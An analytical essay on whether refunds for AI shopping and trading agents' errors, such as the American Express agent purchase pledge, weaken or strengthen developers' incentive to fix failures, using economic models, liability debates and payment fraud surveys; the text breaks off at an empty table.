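# Does compensating users for AI failures weaken the pressure to fix them?

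## Who pays when an AI system fails its user

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone, such as comparing flights and paying for one, with little supervision. Agents make mistakes, and some of these mistakes cost users money. Card networks, insurers and AI companies have begun promising to reimburse users for these losses. Refunds help the users who get them, but their effect on the AI is harder to predict. The company that builds the AI may have less reason to fix the causes of failures if refunds stop users from minding them, but more reason if it pays the refunds itself.

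### The American Express pledge

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. It came with a developer kit, a set of technical specifications that let an agent connect to the American Express network and pay with a stand-in card number. The two main conditions are that American Express has registered the agent and that the agent sends the company the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer has confirmed they want to buy.

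Under the summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, an eligible error is any purchase that deviates from the record of what the cardholder confirmed. If a cardholder confirms a request for a refundable room under $200 and the agent books a nonrefundable one, American Express would repay the full amount, plus other reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake. The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant where possible, so in many cases the merchant, who did nothing wrong, will be the first to give money back. American Express may also turn down a claim when the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" or a "really nice" option, so the pledge may not cover an agent's poor taste or judgement. It applies only to US credit cards that American Express itself issues.

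American Express gives a commercial reason for taking on the cost. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, that agents will improve over time and that confident customers will bring more transactions to the network. Musat, writing for the payments news site The Paypers, quotes the company as saying that customers need to know they will "be protected when things go wrong". American Express gains from volume, so it can treat refunds as a cost of winning business, and it expects the bill to shrink because other companies will improve their agents.

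It is doubtful that the protection has started. American Express worded the pledge in the future tense, and in April it was still developing the registration service that agents need to qualify. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported that in October the company launched a framework for verifying a customer's intent before an agent pays. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published on 12 November, said that American Express "currently" offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. But three weeks later, Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026) described the first product to use the developer kit. In it, American Express promised shoppers the benefits and protections linked to their card but did not mention cover for agent error. Kiplinger probably mistook an announcement for a working product.

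American Express runs a card network. It does not build the agents and cannot retrain a model that misreads dates. The summary terms do not require the company that can retrain the model to contribute to a refund.

### What users get today

Without a pledge like this one, the user usually bears the loss. Liability under card rules depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Kiplinger compares an agent to someone you have lent your credit card to: if that person buys the wrong thing, your bank still treats the purchase as a payment you allowed. Ordinary dispute rights help when the merchant is at fault. ChatGPT Wallet, which has let OpenAI's agents pay merchants since November 2026, keeps those rights but adds no protection against the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) refers to preserving card protections "for eligible disputes", and Newsroom America's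 *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as the example.

For now, a Wallet user reviews the items and the total before each purchase and approves them with a face or fingerprint scan. That step should catch many errors, but it also leaves a record that the user authorised exactly what the agent selected, which will not help a user who notices a mistake a day later. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects the step to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. She imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent, which removes checked bags from the booking. The user authorised every payment,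 and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user for a vague instruction, on the provider of the model that misread it, on the merchant, on the platform that ranked the options or on the payment firm, and Wagman finds no rule for deciding which of them should bear it.

Users also bear the loss when larger sums are involved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on a leveraged bet. Nobody has to repay the user, and researchers have proposed an Agentic Risk Standard to close this gap. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that every provider says the customer bears the loss when an agent trades on a brokerage account.

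Banks have mostly responded by restating this position or by keeping agents out. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, though agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes a November notice in which American Express itself warned customers that agents which sign in with a customer's credentials may lose their connection.

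This default may not last. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether large banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers. The lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the question to reach the courts. Who bears the loss may also depend on the card, because credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The same article cites a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

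### How a refund could weaken or strengthen the pressure

By default, the company that built the agent does not pay for the failure either. The failure affects it indirectly, through what the user does next. An angry user may cancel a subscription, write to customer support, warn other people or sue. The company loses revenue when a user cancels, and learns what went wrong when a user writes to support.

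If a card network refunds the user in full within a few days, the user has little reason to cancel. Any complaint goes to the card network's claims department, which plays no part in building the agent. The developer keeps the customer, pays nothing and may never learn that the purchase went wrong. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a fault that would otherwise have shown up in cancellations and support tickets can persist for years across millions of purchases, while the card network treats the refunds as a running cost.

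Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The textbook case is a driver who parks carelessly because the car is insured. A shopper covered against an AI system's mistakes might likewise give it vaguer instructions or skip the final check. The worry about developers is that a refund from a third party removes the customer's reaction to the failure. This differs from the driver's case because a developer that never paid for failures is not spared any expense by the refund.

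The opposing argument is that compensation strengthens the pressure to fix failures when the developer pays it, because each failure then becomes a direct expense rather than a loss the developer notices only when customers leave. Wagman points to a precedent in payments. When card companies introduced chip cards, they shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted the chip. That party could reduce the fraud by upgrading, and now had a strong incentive to do so.

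Compensating users can weaken or strengthen the pressure on a developer to fix failures, depending on how much of the compensation the developer pays for. Reliability pressure here means what a developer loses from one more failure through payments, lost business, penalties and damage to its reputation. The pass-through share is the fraction of each compensated loss that ends up as a cost to the developer. As an invented example, suppose a failed purchase costs the user $200, a typical user is worth $300 in future profit to the developer, and one failure in five drives the user away. Without compensation, the developer loses an average of $60 per failure. Now suppose refunds cut departures to one in twenty, which reduces the loss from departing users to $15 per failure. If a card network absorbs the whole refund, the pressure on the developer falls by three quarters. If the developer bears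 a share s of the $200, it loses 15 + 200s dollars per failure, which is more than the original $60 when s is above 22.5%.

In general, write L for the user's loss, V for what the user is worth to the developer, and q₀ and q₁ for the chance that a failure drives the user away without and with compensation. Compensation strengthens the pressure when

s > (q₀ − q₁) × V / L

and weakens it when s is smaller. The bigger the loss relative to the value of the customer, the smaller the share that will do. With a cheap mistake and a valuable subscriber the right-hand side can exceed 1, and then even a developer that pays every refund in full feels less pressure than before, because keeping the customer is worth more to it than the refund costs.

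The sum leaves out fines, bad press and the covered users who will still leave because a refund does not give a family its holiday back. It also leaves out growth. If Gebb is right that cover brings more transactions, the same failure rate produces more failures, and each improvement to the agent is worth more in total. A card network that handles thousands of claims could also give the developer a far clearer account of what goes wrong than scattered users would, if it chooses to share one.

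Developers can also respond to the same pressure in different ways. A developer might do root-cause work, meaning work to make the system fail less often. It might instead add a check that stops bad purchases just before payment, bar the agent from difficult tasks, or dispute claims. Some of these alternatives spare users a loss, but the agent still misreads dates as often as before.

### Five kinds of payer

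From here on, "compensation scheme" means any standing promise to cover a user's loss from an AI failure. These schemes differ most in who pays.

- The developer, the company that builds the AI system and can change how often it fails. Several developers already promise to cover business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Here the pass-through share starts at one, and falls only if the developer insures itself.
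- The deployer, a business that offers a product or service built on a developer's system. An airline that honours a fare its chatbot quoted by mistake is paying as a deployer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has insisted that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports. The developer feels the cost if the deployer can claim it back or threatens to change supplier.
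- A payment firm, as in the American Express pledge.
- An insurer, through the new policies that pay for losses from AI errors. Much depends on who buys the policy, and on whether the premium rises with the buyer's own claims.
- A public fund. The US programme for people injured by vaccines shows how one can work: a flat tax on each dose pays for it, so one more injury does not raise the tax on the maker of that particular vaccine.

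American Express may pay the refunds without bearing their cost. It could recover the money from developers by contract, or spread the cost over merchants and cardholders through its fees, in which case developers would pay nothing. Its terms also let it suspend or limit purchases by agents, so it could put pressure on developers by shutting out agents that fail too often. For a developer that wants its product to work at the checkout, that threat might matter more than any bill for refunds. It is unclear whether American Express would act on it against a partner that brings in a lot of business.

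### Why payments, warranties and malpractice

Compensation for AI failures is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on failure rates over several years. Researchers have measured this effect in older fields, where a law or contract changed who paid for a failure and they could compare behaviour before and after. Payment fraud, product warranties and medical malpractice together cover most of the possible arrangements, from manufacturers paying for their own defects to banks paying for fraud committed by strangers.

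Payment fraud is the closest comparison to the American Express pledge, because a financial firm refunds a loss that someone else caused. But no refund rule will make the criminals who commit fraud more careful, so a bank can only screen payments, delay suspicious ones and warn customers. A payment firm has similar tools for AI agents, but the failures come from a developer that is lawful, identifiable and able to fix them. Evidence from fraud is therefore useful for judging how well the firm paying refunds catches failures, but much less useful for judging whether developers will prevent them.

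A manufacturer that gives a warranty causes the defect, pays for the repair and can redesign the part. These conditions favour compensation, and an AI developer that pays its users directly would be in a similar position. The developer can also correct a fault for every user at once by updating the model, whereas a carmaker has to recall cars one by one. But blame is harder to assign for an AI agent than for a washing machine, whose failures depend only somewhat on its owner. Whether an agent buys the right thing depends heavily on what the user asked for, and often on further instructions from a deployer, so the user, deployer and developer can each blame the others.

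Medical failures are usually errors of judgement, so they are the closest match for the errors that American Express may decline to cover. Someone has to decide whether the doctor was careless or the patient unlucky, and an insurer generally pays. A doctor who fears a claim can take more time over the next patient, but how well an agent handles its next case depends on work the developer did months earlier. Claims against any one doctor are rare enough that chance accounts for much of the record, while a single widely used agent could generate thousands of comparable claims in a month, enough for a payer to see which developer's system fails more often.

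## What economic models and simulations predict

No refund scheme covers every failure, because some users never notice the mistake, some do not bother to claim, and the payer will reject some claims. A model of the developer's incentives therefore has to include the total cost to the developer of both compensated and uncompensated failures.

### The developer's decision

L is again the user's loss and s the pass-through share. Write e₀ for the future profit the developer loses on average from a failure when nobody compensates the user, and e₁ for the smaller amount it loses when the user gets the money back. When the scheme compensates a fraction c of failures, reliability pressure is

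c(sL + e₁) + (1 − c)e₀

With no scheme, c is zero and the pressure is simply e₀. The scheme changes it by c(sL + e₁ − e₀), so compensation weakens the pressure exactly when

sL < e₀ − e₁

This is the earlier condition in simpler symbols, and it does not contain the fraction c. Wider coverage makes the change larger without altering its direction, so if a scheme weakens the pressure to fix failures, extending it to more users weakens that pressure further.

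A profit-seeking developer will make any fix that costs less per failure prevented than each failure costs the developer. In an invented example, a failure costs the user $50. The developer loses $20 in business if the user gets nothing back and $5 if the user gets a refund. A fix costs $200,000 and would prevent 6,000 failures in the year before the developer replaces the model, or about $33 per failure.

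| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Developer's loss per failure | What the fix saves | Does the developer make the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $20 | $120,000 | No |
| Full cover, developer pays | $55 | $330,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat-priced third party pays | $5 | $30,000 | No |

The flat-priced third party is a card network or insurer that charges the developer either nothing or a fee that does not depend on how often the system fails.

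The fix is worth making because it costs $200,000 and would save users $300,000. Without a compensation scheme, the developer skips the fix because it loses only $20 in business for every $50 users lose. Making the developer compensate users in full gives it enough financial incentive to make the fix.

Third-party cover does not change this decision, because the developer would have skipped the fix anyway. It does discourage some cheaper fixes. A repair that prevented the same 6,000 failures for $100,000 would be worth making without a scheme, but not once a card network took over the refunds. The same is true of any such repair costing between $30,000 and $120,000, which customer dissatisfaction alone would normally prompt the developer to make.

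With full cover, a developer that bears 30% of each $50 refund loses $20 per failure (0.3 × $50 + $5), the same as with no scheme. The $200,000 fix saves the developer money only if its share is at least about 57%. At a share of 40%, compensation strengthens the pressure to fix the fault, but not enough for the developer to fix it.

Developer-paid cover also gives the developer a reason to refuse valid claims, which the table does not show. A compensated failure costs the developer $55 and an uncompensated one $20, so refusing a valid claim saves $35. The fix saves $55 per failure but costs $33, for a net gain of about $22. A developer that judges its own claims would therefore gain more by refusing valid claims than by fixing the system, at least until users who expected a refund became angrier than users who were never promised one.

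### Premiums that do not follow failures

A developer's total payments can be very different from what one more failure costs it. Suppose a developer buys insurance at a premium that is large enough to fund every refund but stays the same however often the system fails. The developer pays for all the compensation, but s is still zero because one more failure does not raise the premium. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) mention the general problem in a footnote to *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, where they write that insured firms do not pay directly for the harm they cause.

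Premiums that follow risk may do little to preserve the pressure to fix AI agents. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an insurer cannot price an agent from its model alone, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a bank's payment system. They therefore price each job from the customer, the task and the trace, the log of what the agent did. On a synthetic portfolio, prices based on the product alone missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on the trace. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial users received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

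In this arrangement the customer buys the policy. An accurate premium shows the customer which jobs are dangerous, but it affects the developer only if customers switch to a safer system. Xu and colleagues also distinguish transferring a loss from preventing it, and find that better pricing alone only transfers it. The worst losses fell when the insurer used the same data to stop risky actions or send them for review before they took effect. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, such controls cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. That is a large benefit to customers, but the controls catch failures late, and the agent is still just as likely to try to delete the database.

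### When the user could also have prevented it

The user of a shopping agent often also contributes to its failures, by giving a vague instruction or approving a basket without reading it. Economists call this double moral hazard. Supplier and user both affect the failure rate, so covering either one's loss makes that party less careful. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models warranties when buyer and seller separately choose actions that affect how well the product performs. Double moral hazard helps explain why warranties tend to cover only part of a buyer's loss.

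If the developer refunds a fraction r of the user's loss L, the developer stands to lose rL and the user (1 − r)L. Each will take every worthwhile precaution only if they stand to lose all of L, and no value of r makes that true for both.

Suppose, in the same invented example of a $50 loss, that reading the basket carefully takes $4 worth of the user's time and has a one in ten chance of preventing a failure. The check is worth $5 to a user who would get no refund, so that user makes it. Once the refund exceeds 20% of the loss, the user stops checking. The developer makes the $200,000 fix only once the refund exceeds 38%, assuming that lost business falls steadily from $20 to $5 as the refund rises. No refund level therefore leads both the user to check and the developer to make the fix. If the check takes only $2 worth of time, any refund between 38% and 60% leads to both.

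A refund reduces the user's loss from a failure whether the developer or a third party pays it, but when a third party pays, the developer doesn't bear that loss. Full third-party cover could therefore make users careless and leave the developer under less pressure to fix failures than if users had no cover.

*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) assumes that buyers cannot easily judge how well a product is made and that sellers cannot watch how buyers treat it. Under these assumptions, the best warranty balances the seller's incentive to make the product well against the buyer's incentive to take care of it. Cooper and Ross use this trade-off to explain why warranties expire long before the product wears out, and find that under certain conditions a two-period warranty can remove the incentive problem altogether.

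AI agents partly undermine the assumption that sellers can't see how buyers use a product. A washing machine keeps no record of how its owner loaded it, but an agent's logs can include the user's exact instruction, and American Express requires a record of what the customer confirmed. If the payer can tell clear requests from careless ones, it can refund failures in full when the request was clear and refuse when it was careless. This gives users a reason to write clear requests and gives a developer that funds the refunds a reason to carry them out correctly. But the payer also saves money by calling a request careless, so it matters who makes that judgement.

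### Whether customers already supply the pressure

How much good or harm compensation does depends heavily on e₀, the business a developer loses when nobody compensates the user. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that this kind of loss is already large for many widely sold products. It argues that product liability, the legal duty of manufacturers to pay customers injured by their products, improves safety only by adding to the precautions that customers and regulators would have brought about anyway, and that it may add very little.

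In their examples, customers reacted strongly to reports of danger. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. They also describe an ideal case, in which a $25 guard on a chainsaw would save its owner $100 in accident losses. An owner who understands this will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer fits it without the threat of a lawsuit.

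In the pressure model, e₀ equals L if users are perfectly informed, because they would pay less for a product by exactly the amount they expect to lose from it. A full refund would then reduce e₁ to zero, so the condition for weaker pressure becomes sL < L. Compensation therefore weakens the pressure if the developer pays less than 100% of the refund, and leaves it unchanged if the developer pays all of it. If users never connect their loss to the product, e₀ is zero and any positive developer share strengthens the pressure. Developer-paid compensation is therefore most useful where users are badly informed, and third-party compensation does the most damage where they are well informed.

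AI agents probably produce both situations. A family that arrives to find its hotel booked for the wrong weekend knows what happened, but a shopper whose agent overlooked a cheaper seller may never find out. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react weakly when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product, and many agent errors fit at least one of these descriptions.

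Polinsky and Shavell also cite statistical studies. George Priest found that US accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s did not visibly respond to a great expansion of product liability, though his figures included accidents that had nothing to do with products. Liability spending by manufacturers of small private aircraft grew about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to it. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these small or invisible benefits against legal expenses, which exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

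Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied in the same journal that this evidence could not support such a strong conclusion. They called the sales figures anecdotes and pointed out that customers learn about dangers slowly. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, since an aircraft maker has strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits. There is also contrary evidence from a 1983 interview study, in which executives of large firms reported that liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what they should change.

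One objection to relying on customers' reactions instead of lawsuits is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce each other. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that reporters then publicise and regulators act on. Removing lawsuits could therefore weaken customers' reactions too.

Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics had not cited a single study showing that liability reduced accident rates. This is fair, but there are so few studies, most of them using rough data, that the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that there is none. Two earlier reviews of the same literature, which Goldberg and Zipursky cite, also reached no firm conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky do not dispute Polinsky and Shavell's point about counting only what liability adds, which is much harder to challenge.

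Refunding a simple claim involves far less legal expense than a lawsuit, so the objection that liability is expensive applies less to refund schemes for AI agents. But liability adds to the pressure that customers' reactions put on developers, while a third-party refund removes some of that pressure. If Polinsky and Shavell are right that customers' reactions are the main reason products are made safe, they have more reason than their critics to worry about a scheme that calms customers at no cost to the developer.

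The pressure model leaves out publicity, because it assumes that a refund changes only the behaviour of the user who receives it. Users who get their money back quickly have little reason to post a complaint or talk to a reporter, so other users are less likely to hear about the fault. The developer would then also lose less from uncompensated failures, and the scheme would need a higher pass-through share to offset this.

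### Outsiders, very large losses and extra use

The risk of losing customers gives a company little reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which loses business if its food poisons diners but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. For outsiders like these, e₀ and e₁ are both close to zero, so any payment the developer has to make strengthens the pressure to fix failures.

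Compensation schemes for users don't cover other parties' losses. If a merchant takes back an order it filled correctly because an agent made a mistake, the merchant bears a cost and has no claim under the American Express pledge. A developer that had to fund users' refunds might save money at merchants' expense, for example by having its agent book several hotels and cancel the doubtful ones later. This would reduce the number of claims but leave the hotels with empty rooms.

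Very large losses cause a different problem, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. Imagine a company with $2 million in assets whose agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of destroying $100 million worth of customers' data. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $2,000. It would turn down a $50,000 safeguard that removed the danger completely, even if its pass-through share were nominally 100%.

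An insurer can hold far more money than a small developer, but a single fault in a popular model can hit all of the insurer's customers at once. Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies does not solve this. Write q for the chance of a shared failure, such as a faulty update. As the number of policies grows, ordinary bad luck averages out, but the variance of the average claim never falls below

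q(1 − q) × (expected claim in a shared failure − expected claim otherwise)²

If a shared failure has a 1% chance of occurring and raises the expected claim by $100, the standard deviation of the average claim stays near $10 per policy, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or ten million. Xu and colleagues conclude that such cover needs limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop. Each of these leaves part of the worst losses with users, other insurers or taxpayers. The pass-through share is therefore likely to be lowest for the failures that do the most harm.

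Compensation should also lead people to use agents more, and for larger purchases. Goldberg and Zipursky mention Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue's argument that insured consumers buy risky products they would otherwise avoid. Polinsky and Shavell answered that ordinary insurance is not broad enough to distort purchases much. A pledge to refund every error in full might well be broad enough to do so.

Extra use makes each fix worth more to the developer, but use would have to grow a lot to offset the effect of third-party cover. In the worked example, this cover cuts the developer's loss per failure from $20 to $5, so use would have to quadruple for the fix to be worth as much to the developer as with no scheme. For the fix to go ahead, use would have to grow almost sevenfold. Larger purchases would not make the fix worth more to a developer that pays no part of the refund, whether it is $50 or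 $500, unless bigger mistakes also drive away more customers.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed proposal for compensating users of AI agents, along with a simulation of it. Their Agentic Risk Standard is an open-source set of rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. They argue that users who cannot limit their losses will give agents only low-stakes tasks, and that no amount of training can eliminate the risk of failure.

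Under the standard, the user and the provider of the agent sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee, the deadline and the test of success. The user's fee then goes into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. After the job, an evaluator checks the result against the agreement and either releases the fee to the provider or returns it to the user. Escrow is enough to protect the user when the job is a report or a set of slides, because the user has risked only the fee.

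Some jobs require the agent to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk. The underwriter estimates how likely the job is to fail, quotes the user a premium and may require the provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if the job fails. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel or go ahead without protection.

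In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user called Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The provider negotiates a $2 fee and posts $1 of collateral, and the underwriter charges Andy a $0.20 premium. If the agent then lost the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, the provider would forfeit its fee and collateral, and the underwriter would bear the other $9 of Andy's loss. If the provider were a small company running its agent on another firm's model, it would lose the $3 itself, and the firm that trained the model would lose nothing unless a contract between them required it to pay.

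For the simulation, Hua and colleagues gave the underwriter specific formulas. Let M be the amount of money in the job and p̂ the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The collateral D is a fraction σ of M, where

σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p̂ − m))) and D = σM

This fraction rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero for safe jobs towards one for risky jobs. It reaches one half when p̂ equals the midpoint m, and k sets how steeply it rises. The premium Π covers the loss that the underwriter expects to be left with after taking the collateral, plus a margin λ, the loading, for costs and profit:

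Π = p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

For a $1,000 job, with a midpoint of 15%, a steepness of 20 and no loading, a provider with a 15% chance of failure posts $500 in collateral and the user pays a $75 premium. If the chance of failure is 30%, the provider posts about $953 and the premium falls to about $14, because the collateral covers nearly the whole $1,000. Coverage can therefore cost less with the less reliable provider, and users who judge reliability by the premium would sometimes choose the wrong agent.

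### What 5,000 simulated jobs can show

The simulation runs 5,000 jobs. For each, the program randomly picks an amount of money and a true chance of failure, which averages 15%. The simulated user looks at a noisy record of 100 past jobs and buys cover if the expected loss exceeds the premium. The provider agrees to post collateral 90% of the time when the collateral required is negligible, and this rate falls steadily to 10% when the collateral equals the job's full amount. If the provider refuses, the user goes ahead without cover half the time and otherwise cancels.

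Hua and colleagues first varied the loading, with an underwriter that estimates every risk perfectly.

| | Loading 0 | Loading 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who buy cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Fall in users' losses | 61% | 24% |

At zero loading, the underwriter ended with a balance of −1,412 and was insolvent. At a loading of 0.1, it ended with 3,419. Across all the loadings, underwriting prevented between 12% and 23% of failures.

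The fall in users' losses overstates their gain, because the calculation leaves out the premiums they paid. In the $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure, cover removes an expected loss of $150, but the user pays $75 for it. The user's net gain is the other $75, which comes from the provider's collateral. The calculation also makes bad underwriting look good. In another test, users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed every sign of risk and charged almost nothing. Because cover was so cheap, 82% of users bought it, and the underwriter finished at −67,483.

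An underwriter needs a margin because one that only breaks even on average will eventually have a run of losses it cannot pay. Hua and colleagues take the insolvency at zero loading as proof of this need, but that single result is weak evidence. With perfect estimates and no loading, the premium equals the expected payout, so the underwriter should break even on average, and the −1,412 depends on which large jobs happened to fail in that run.

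No provider in the simulation becomes more reliable, so the avoided failures don't show that compensation can make agents more reliable. The program draws each job's chance of failure from a distribution that stays fixed whatever happens to the provider. Forfeiting collateral doesn't make a provider fail less often afterwards, and no simulated company can spend money to lower its failure rate.

Failures fall because risky jobs do not go ahead. When the collateral is negligible, the provider refuses 10% of the time and half of those users cancel, so 5% of jobs are cancelled. When the collateral equals the whole sum, 45% are cancelled. Since collateral rises with risk, the cancelled jobs are more likely than average to fail. Raising the loading made cover much less popular but had no consistent effect on the number of failures avoided. The share of failures avoided depended on the collateral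 formula, ranging from 7% when only very risky jobs needed much collateral to about 31% when even fairly safe jobs did.

An underwriter that screened out bad jobs well would protect users, but most of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded. A job with a 30% chance of failure, for example, would succeed seven times in ten. More importantly, an agent that fails at 15% of its jobs in the simulation keeps failing at that rate, so the simulation cannot show whether compensation gives anyone more or less reason to fix an agent.

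Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as deliberately minimal and list the effect of deposits and reimbursement on providers' incentives as a subject for future research. Hua told Lichtenberg that the standard deals with the financial consequences of a model's failure and complements research on making failures rarer.

The pressure model gives some idea of what might happen if providers could respond. If the provider is also the developer, and the escrowed fee is ignored, the collateral sets the pass-through share, because a provider that posts half the sum loses half of it in a failure. With the earlier invented numbers, and the same midpoint of 15% and steepness of 20, a provider that fails 15% of the time faces a pressure of $30 per failure, up from $20 with no scheme. The $200,000 fix would become worthwhile for providers that fail more than about 16% of the time. But a provider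 that fails only 5% of the time posts so little collateral that its pressure drops to about $11, and every provider with a failure rate below about 11% has less to lose from a failure than with no scheme.

Providers would have another reason to improve, because a better record reduces the money they must set aside for each job and makes underwriters more willing to accept them. Whether this would make up for the weaker pressure on the more reliable providers depends on how much it costs them to tie up money and how quickly underwriters notice an improvement.

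## Experiments and surveys on how covered users and suppliers behave

In the pressure model, users who get their money back are less likely to leave, and suppliers work harder to prevent failures when failures cost them more. The worry about compensation is justified only if both assumptions hold. If refunded users stay as angry as before, a third-party refund removes no pressure, and if suppliers ignore the pressure anyway, removing it does no harm. Researchers have tested the two assumptions separately, mostly in fields other than AI.

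In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between customers who leave a supplier that lets them down (exit) and those who stay and complain (voice). A refund could make customers less likely to do either.

### Whether a refund restores goodwill

Marketing researchers use the term "service recovery paradox" for the idea that customers end up happier after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. In the meta-analysis *Service Recovery Paradox* (2007), De Matos, Henrique and Rossi found that, on average, the paradox held for satisfaction. They found no significant difference from customers who had no failure in intention to buy again, what customers told other people or their image of the company.

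That is weak support for the paradox but fairly strong support for the worry that compensation weakens the pressure to fix failures. A developer has less reason to fix them if refunded users come back at the usual rate, even if they are no happier than before, and a difference too small to detect suggests that many would come back. But stated intentions are a poor guide to what customers do. Service recovery also usually comes from the company at fault, which then gets the goodwill, whereas when a card network pays, the goodwill may go to the network.

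Victims of payment fraud come closer to that case. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal posing as a genuine seller, relative or bank tricks someone into sending money. Many victims meet the criminal through an advert or listing on an online platform, but any refund comes from a bank. The platform is roughly in the developer's position because it can remove the cause of the loss while someone else pays for it.

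The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey* (2024) covered 1,509 people, 484 of whom had been victims in the previous five years. It compared 258 victims who got some or all of their money back with 219 who got nothing. Among victims without a refund, 49% said they trusted social media companies less than before the fraud, compared with 39% of refunded victims. Refunds from their banks were therefore associated with only a somewhat smaller loss of trust in the platforms, and both groups held much the same organisations responsible.

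Only 2% of victims changed banks because of the fraud, while 24% stopped using certain websites or payment methods. About 53% reported the fraud to their bank and 27% to the platform where it took place, and many said they hoped to get their money back. A card network's refunds might similarly divert complaints about AI agents from the developers to the network, although a bank at least knows a good deal about fraud.

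When the victims chose what had mattered most to them afterwards, 67% picked getting their money back and 19% picked seeing the advert or other content taken down. Among victims without a refund, 31% picked the takedown. This may be because people who have their money back care less about removing the cause, or because people with no hope of a refund picked the next best option.

None of these differences proves that refunds changed anyone's mind, because the refunds weren't assigned at random. Victims who got one probably differed from the rest in how much they lost, how quickly they noticed and whether they reported the fraud.

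### Whether cover makes users careless

In the same survey, about 65% of refunded victims said the experience had made them more vigilant and informed about fraud, compared with 46% of victims who were not refunded. The Payment Systems Regulator took this as evidence against the assumption that reimbursement encourages complacency.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the victims were describing themselves, and banks may have refused the most careless claimants, which would produce the same gap. More importantly, moral hazard arises before a loss, among people who expect to be compensated. These victims described their attitude after a fraud, and only 26% of those who got a refund felt reassured that they would get one next time, so most of them had little reason to take less care.

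In Britain, refunds for victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud became compulsory in certain circumstances on 7 October 2024. In August 2025, the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) questioned 506 people who had fallen victim since November 2024, along with a representative sample of adults. Of the victims, 71% had not heard of the refund policy and only 6% had definitely heard of it. Only 27% of all adults were confident of getting their money back if they sent it to a fraudster. A rule that few people know about can hardly have made many of them careless. American Express's pledge, by contrast, can win customers' confidence only if they know about it, so a lack of carelessness in Britain would not show that an advertised guarantee is harmless.

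| Victims' answers | Survey | With a refund | Without a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
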